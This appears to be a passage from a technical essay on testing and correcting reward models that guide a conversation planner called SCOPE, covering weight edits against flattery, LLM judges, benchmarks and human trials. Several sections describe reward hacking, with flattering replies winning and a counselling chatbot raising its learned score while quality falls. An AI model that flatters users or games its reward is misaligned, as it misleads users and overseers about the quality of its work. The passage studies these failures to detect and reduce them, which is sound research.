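This assumes that κ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 pairs, the penalty happens to reverse the mistake, because flattery varies less in the data. With a million, the weights are almost certain, so the penalty nearly vanishes and the planner chooses the flattering reply. The extra labels reduce uncertainty about what users approve of, but they don't correct the mistake, because users approve of flattery.

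Correcting this requires new information about which replies are good. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use a small number of corrective pairs to edit a linear reward model's weights without retraining it. Each pair has a good reply and a "hacked" one with a particular fault, such as invented authority or missing caveats. The method has four steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the reward model scores the hacked reply higher.
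2. For each kind of fault, average the differences between the hacked and good replies' embeddings, and scale the result to length one.
3. Combine these directions into the space that they span, and let P be the projection onto it.
4. Replace the weights η with η − αPη, where α sets the strength of the edit.

The toy weights (0.8, 0.4) give the flattering reply 0.60 and the plain one 0.52. The difference between the replies is (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to unit length. With α = 1, the new weights are (0.84, 0.28), and both replies score 0.532. They tie because removing the whole component along a direction means that movement in that direction no longer changes the score. With α = 1.25, the weights are (0.85, 0.25), and the plain reply scores higher, 0.535 to 0.515. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues, who tuned α on separate validation data, chose values between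 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight of their reward models. The edited weights also rank A above B, by 0.90 to 0.76.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of fault, many of them in legal and compliance questions. For each reward model, they edited out three or four of the faults it handled worst, using about twenty training pairs for each. On new pairs with those faults, the models then preferred the good reply 86% of the time on average, up from 62%. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general preference data reached 70%. (These averages come from the paper's table, and its text gives a slightly smaller gain.) On the other faults, five models improved and three became worse by up to 1.9 points.

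HARVE suits a planner like SCOPE because the harm score is already a weighted sum of the embedding, and the edit adds no computation during planning. But HARVE can only remove faults for which the builder has examples. If the hacked replies also tend to be more polite, the edit may reduce the weight on politeness. Liu and colleagues tested the edited models on pairs of replies but did not use them to guide a search, and a search might find other errors. SCOPE's transition model is also trained to predict the original score accurately, so a builder who edits the weights should check its predictions again and may have to retrain it.

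### Rescoring the candidates as text

The planner's candidate replies are text, so a stronger LLM can judge them before the chatbot sends one. The LLM has access to details that the embedding may have lost, such as a wrong refund deadline, and its score doesn't depend on the transition model. Judging takes only one call for the whole set, or one call per candidate in parallel.

The judge should not be trained on the same labels as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained chatbots with two judges: a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and PaLM 2, a Google LLM that was not trained on those data. With PaLM 2 as the judge, they found more cases in which further training made the replies worse. They evaluated chatbots after training, so the experiment only indirectly supports rescoring a planner's candidates.

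Letting the judge make the final choice could undo the benefit of planning. In the refund example, a judge that reads only the replies may prefer the apology to the question about the order number, as raters did when they considered only the immediate reward. The builder can instead use the judge to remove replies with clear faults, such as false statements or unsafe advice, and keep the planner's ranking for the rest. With only five candidates, the judge can check all of them, so a good reply can still be chosen even if the search ranked it fourth.

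The judge can't check most of what the planner scored, because the simulated later turns have no text. If the reward model overrated one of those turns, the judge sees only an ordinary first reply and has no reason to remove it. An LLM could write a short continuation of each of the two leading candidates for the judge to read, but this brings back the delay that planning in semantic space was meant to avoid, so it is more practical for a few important decisions, such as whether to close a complaint, than for every message.

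## Testing the reward model before and after it drives the planner

The builder has to test the reward model before connecting it to the planner, because checking the candidate replies can't show whether the planner correctly scored the simulated turns it used to evaluate them. The first and easiest tests need only logged conversations, and a model that fails them isn't worth connecting to a planner. Later tests need the transition model, then the whole planner, and finally people.

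### Tests on logged conversations

The builder first has to hold out users as well as whole conversations, because a model can score well on familiar users just by recognising their writing style. Suppose half of the users rate 90% of their conversations positively and the other half only 30%. A model that only recognises users can predict "positive" for the first half and "negative" for the second, and be right 80% of the time. With new users, it can do no better than always predicting "positive", which is right 60% of the time. If accuracy falls this much when users are held out too, the model has mostly learned who is writing. The transition model also has to train without the test conversations, or later test results will look too good.

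The next measure is pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. The builder should report it separately for pairs with the same history and pairs from different contexts. A model that scores 75% on the first kind and 52% on the second can compare replies but not situations, probably because nothing in its training fixed the constant added to the reward in each context. The builder should also compare these percentages with the highest accuracy that rater error allows. If each rater independently picks the better reply 85% of the time, two raters agree on about 75% of pairs, and even a perfect model matches only 85% of one rater's labels.

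The test pairs should be replies from the chatbot that the planner will use. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on replies from a public dataset and another on replies from their own LLM. An existing reward model supplied the correct rankings. The first model ranked 76.2% of the public pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the LLM's own pairs. The second ranked 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of the LLM's pairs correctly, so testing only on the public data would have favored the model that was worse at ranking the LLM's replies.

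Calibration measures whether the scores are the right size. For a model trained on numeric labels, the builder sorts the held-out conversations into ten groups by predicted score and compares each group's average prediction with its average label. For a Bradley-Terry model, the builder groups pairs by the predicted chance of winning. If replies that should win 90% of the time win only 70%, the model predicts log-odds of 2.2 where the real value is 0.85, so it exaggerates differences by a factor of 2.6. This is usually harmless if the factor is the same everywhere, but if it is 1 for refunds and 2.6 for tax, the planner will give too much weight to turns about tax.

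*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a related test called Ties. Its prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A good model scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong than among the right answers. Suppose three right answers score 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61, and a wrong one scores 0.58. The ranking is correct, but the right answers differ by up to 0.09 for no reason, while the lowest of them is only 0.03 above the wrong answer. When a planner adds up such scores, the arbitrary differences can outweigh the difference between right and wrong. A builder can run the same test with five equally good ways of asking for an order number.

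### Pairs with one flaw

The pairs used earlier to test an embedding, such as "The refund arrived" and "The refund hasn't arrived", work equally well for testing the finished reward model. Longer conversations need pairs in which one turn goes wrong. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs to test LLMs as judges. Both conversations in a pair concern the same document, and one has a single flaw in one turn, such as contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction or inventing a fact. The better conversation gives the assistant the same chance to make that mistake. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something that the document can't answer, and the assistant admits it. A judge therefore can't find the worse conversation just by looking for a difficult question.

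Tang and colleagues credit a judge only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. A reward model outputs only a score, but the builder can compute that score after every turn and see where it drops most. Guessing finds the flawed turn in a five-turn conversation 20% of the time, so a model that picks the better conversation in 80% of pairs but finds the flawed turn in only 25% is probably relying on something other than the flaw, such as style. Under SCOPE's difference rule, that model would also penalise the wrong reply.

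A reward model's failures on synthetic pairs are worth reading before blaming the model, because some of the pairs may be mislabeled. An LLM wrote all 1,200 of Tang and colleagues' original pairs, and automatic checks rejected 379. The researchers examined 120 of the pairs that remained after further filtering, and the wrong and ambiguous labels were concentrated among those that judges found hardest.

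### Tests on predicted embeddings

The reward model can pass these tests and still fail on the vectors it receives during planning. To check this, the builder runs the transition model on logged conversations and scores the predicted state after one turn, two turns and so on.

Predictions have to be compared with real outcomes in groups, because different users might answer the same reply differently. Where the predicted states score about 0.7, the real states that followed should also average about 0.7. If they average 0.55, the planner will be too optimistic about such replies. Pair accuracy can also be compared across depths. If it falls from 75% on real embeddings to 70% after one predicted turn and 55% after four, looking four turns ahead adds mostly noise.

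The builder should then repeat the comparison on only the replies the planner prefers. If predictions are right on average over all candidates but 0.2 too high for the chosen replies, this suggests that the search is picking replies because their predicted rewards are too high.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Many builders choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which usually measures how often the model ranks replies correctly. Two papers disagree on whether higher scores predict better results, because they used the reward models differently. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the reward models were used to train a chatbot. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that scores on its own benchmark correlated with better results when the reward models only selected among finished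 answers to coding and maths problems.

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with *RewardBench 2*. In most of its 1,865 prompts, the model must pick the one right reply out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This leaves about a quarter of the variance in answer quality unexplained, so the benchmark is better at ruling out poor models than at deciding between two good ones.

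They also used 17 reward models to train a chatbot. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. The chatbots were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of LLMs than the chatbot, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

Razin and colleagues give one reason why accuracy predicts so little about training. They shrank the differences between replies' true rewards without changing the replies' order, which gave a reward model with 100% accuracy. A chatbot trained on it improved more slowly than chatbots trained on reward models with about 60% to 66% accuracy on the same LLM's replies, because a chatbot learns little from replies with nearly equal scores. In these runs, the early gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy. The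 correlation with accuracy means little because it comes from a handful of models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and nearly equal scores.

This slowdown doesn't directly affect a planner, because a planner doesn't train the chatbot. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for best-of-N sampling. In tree search, however, the scale of the scores also matters, because the size of the exploration bonus doesn't depend on the reward model. If all the score differences shrink to a tenth and the builder doesn't lower λ, the weight on the bonus, the search will spread its rollouts almost evenly over good and bad replies. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for SCOPE because they had scaled down the rewards. Anyone who replaces the reward model has to set λ again.

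The multi-turn benchmarks of 2026 were built for somewhat different purposes. *RankJudge* tests LLM judges. Graf and colleagues test chatbots, as does *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which uses 209 Chinese tasks that run for 12 to 76 turns. A builder can still borrow from them, for example by adapting Graf and colleagues' comparison to a reward model. The model would rank two replies on their own, and then again at the end of a ten-turn conversation that doesn't change which is better.

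In *RankJudge*, Tang and colleagues also ranked 21 LLMs by how well they compared two conversations and by how well they rated each conversation alone from 1 to 10. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, so skill at comparing doesn't fully carry over to scoring alone, which is what a reward model does. A scorer selected for its pair accuracy may therefore not be the best one to use as a reward model.

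### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model's accuracy on pairs can miss problems that appear when a chatbot is trained to maximise its score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot to maximise a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They also scored the chatbot on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations. The learned score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

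The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a test on single pairs would not flag the problem, which appears only when someone reads many replies together. A builder can check a planner for the same kind of repetition by counting the most common openings and closing questions in its conversations.

Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 pairs to train the reward model not to reward the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A chatbot trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined on MindEval, this time with mostly different habits. The same happened when the chatbot was trained on its average score in conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient.

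Their independent measure was itself an LLM judge, so they repeated the main evaluation with two other judges. The average score late in training was 0.26 to 0.50 below the peak, depending on the judge. Some drop would be expected even without a real decline, because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements. Training changes a chatbot far more than choosing among five replies does, so a planner may show a smaller effect or none.

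### Raising the planning budget step by step

The most direct test of a planner is to let it search harder and see whether the conversations keep improving:

1. Keep the reward model, the transition model and the opening messages the same throughout.
2. Begin with a random choice among the candidates, then roughly triple the number of rollouts at each step, going well past what a live chatbot could afford. A simulated user can supply the answers, since it doesn't mind waiting.
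3. Score the real embeddings of the finished conversations with the reward model.
4. Have people score the same conversations without knowing the budget, using a question such as "How far did the user get towards a solution?"
5. Plot both averages against the budget.

The planner's forecasts are a poor substitute for the learned score in step 3. Lucky rollouts inflate the forecast for the chosen reply at small budgets, and the forecasts assume random replies in later turns. They are still useful for comparison, because if they rise with the budget but the learned score of the finished conversations doesn't, the problem is probably in the predicted points.

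The following numbers are invented. They assume five candidates, 400 conversations at each budget, and SCOPE's average of 0.18 seconds per rollout.

| Rollouts per candidate | Planning time per turn | Learned score | Raters' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.7 seconds | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9 seconds | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
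| 30 | 27 seconds | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 90 seconds | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 270 seconds | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The learned score rises throughout, so a builder who used it alone would choose the largest budget. The raters' score peaks at 0.61 with 30 rollouts, then falls to 0.53. If single conversations vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two budgets has a standard error of about 0.02, so the fall is real, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.61 could easily be chance. The builder should stop at ten rollouts, which give nearly all of the benefit and leave some margin before the decline. Ten rollouts take nine seconds at SCOPE's speed, so a live chatbot would have to use three rollouts until the planner runs faster.

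A widening gap between the learned score and the raters' score is a warning even while both are rising, as they are at 30 rollouts. The gap is meaningful only if the two scores use the same scale. A Bradley-Terry score has arbitrary units, so the builder can convert both measures to standard deviations above random choice. If the learned score rises but the raters' score never does, reducing the budget won't help, and the reward model needs different labels or a different embedding. The number of candidates and the search depth need their own tests, since each also changes how hard the planner searches.

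An LLM can replace the raters in a first pass, but it shouldn't be one that wrote the conversations or supplied the labels. GPT-5.5 wrote Tang and colleagues' pairs and ranked second among the 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 kept almost the same order. Li and colleagues' test may have the same bias, because Gemini had every role in it.

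### What SCOPE's evaluation establishes

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on 100 conversation openers from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 100 from DailyDialog. Each conversation ran for five turns, with one LLM writing the candidate replies and another playing the user. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives their DailyDialog results relative to choosing replies at random. The method in the first row scores only the reply itself, which for message length means picking the longest reply. The method in the second row uses simulated user answers one turn ahead.

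| Method | Tokens written by the user | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply now | −72 ± 7.5 | +18 ± 7.9 |
| One turn ahead | +37 ± 10 | −11 ± 14.5 |
| SCOPE, 2 seconds | +122 ± 12 | +29 ± 7 |
| SCOPE, 2.5 seconds | +131 ± 15 | +35 ± 3.9 |
| SCOPE, 3 seconds | +148 ± 15 | +41 ± 5.1 |

The gain of 148 tokens is strong evidence that SCOPE can increase the quantity it plans for. It is about ten times the stated uncertainty, and it comes from counting tokens in finished text, not from a predicted score.

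It is less clear how well the result carries over to new kinds of conversation. One appendix describes DailyDialog as absent from the training data of both the transition model and the reward model, but another lists it as a source for the reward model. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the LMSYS openers out of training.

The budgets in the table cover only a small part of the test described above. Two seconds allow about 11 rollouts, and three allow about 16. The tokens rose by 26 from the two-second budget to the three-second budget. If the uncertainties are independent standard errors, the standard error of that increase is 19, so it may be due to chance. The table would not show a decline that occurs only at larger budgets.

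Chen and colleagues also report that SCOPE collected more reward with one second of planning than a text-based tree search did with 70, and they attribute this to SCOPE's larger number of rollouts. But at the planners' average speeds for a search depth of six, SCOPE can do between five and six rollouts in one second, and the text-based search can do about four in 70 seconds, which is too few to try each of the five candidates once. The comparison shows that SCOPE gets better results sooner, but both planners had done very little searching. SCOPE may have led because its ensemble predicts something close to the average user answer, which makes a single rollout less noisy than one in text. We don't know how the two would compare with a hundred rollouts each.

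The harmlessness results come from a chatbot instructed to continue even if the topic was unsafe, harmful or illegal, and to avoid warnings. Chen and colleagues also chose the LLM that played the user partly because it lacked moderation. These choices produce more harmful conversations for the planner to avoid. The planner would have less to improve with an ordinary chatbot that already refuses such requests.

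In both experiments, SCOPE was evaluated on the same reward it planned for, so the results would look equally good even if long messages were an unreliable sign of engagement or the classifier missed some kind of harm.

The only outside check was the number of questions the simulated user asked. It averaged 3.31 per conversation with SCOPE and 2.99 with random choice, a difference of about one question every three conversations. The count doesn't simply rise with message length. Looking one turn ahead produced longer messages than random choice on DailyDialog, but slightly fewer questions overall (2.95). The higher count with SCOPE is therefore some evidence that its replies engaged the simulated user, rather than only making the user's messages longer.

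That support is weak because Chen and colleagues give no uncertainty for these averages, and the simulated user's instructions invited it to ask questions. A question can also mean that the previous answer was unclear. Someone who asks three times when the refund will arrive may count as engaged, but they are staying only because they still need an answer.

### Simulated users and a small human trial

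Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM can't perfectly simulate how people respond, but they didn't measure the difference. Their transition models predicted people's messages less well than the LLM's replies, which is indirect evidence of a difference. A simulated user is also an LLM, so its messages are probably more predictable than a real user's.

Some differences between simulated and real users come from SCOPE's set-up. Its simulated user always stayed for five turns, had no refund to wait for and didn't notice how long the planner took. The shorter conversations in Chai's delay experiment suggest that real users do notice delays.

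A builder can measure part of the difference between simulated and real users from logs. They cut a few hundred logged conversations just before a user's message, have the simulated user write that message, and compare the simulated messages with the real ones on measures such as average length, the share that contain a question, and how often the user complains or says goodbye. A simulated user who writes twice as much as a real one can still be useful if the same replies lead both to write more. To test this, the builder can take two versions of the chatbot that have already run with real users and check whether the version that did better with them also does better with the simulated user.

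A small trial with people should separate the effect of better replies from the effect of waiting. That takes three groups, with each person staying in one group throughout:

| Group | Choice of reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | None |
| 2 | Random | Same as the planner's |
| 3 | Planner | Planner's own |

The difference between groups 2 and 3 is the benefit of planning, and the difference between groups 1 and 2 is the harm from the delay. The builder can decide whether to use the planner by comparing groups 1 and 3.

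Where possible, the main measure should come from outside the conversation, such as whether the company's records show that the refund went out. Another useful check is whether the user returned with the same problem within a week. Raters who don't know which group a conversation came from can judge things that aren't in the records, such as politeness or bad advice. They should record both how many of the user's requirements the chatbot met and whether it met all of them. *Hy-MultiTurn* reports both kinds of score because partial credit can hide an error that makes an answer unusable. A chatbot that gets four details of a refund right and the deadline wrong would score 80%, but the user could still lose the money.

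The trial should also record the learned score and the length of the user's messages. If problems are solved less often in conversations with long user messages, message length is the wrong reward for this chatbot, whatever the simulated results were.

With 100 people in each group and about two-thirds of problems solved, the difference in solve rates between two groups has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is enough to detect a planner that makes conversations much worse, but reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% takes about 350 people per group, and one from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500.
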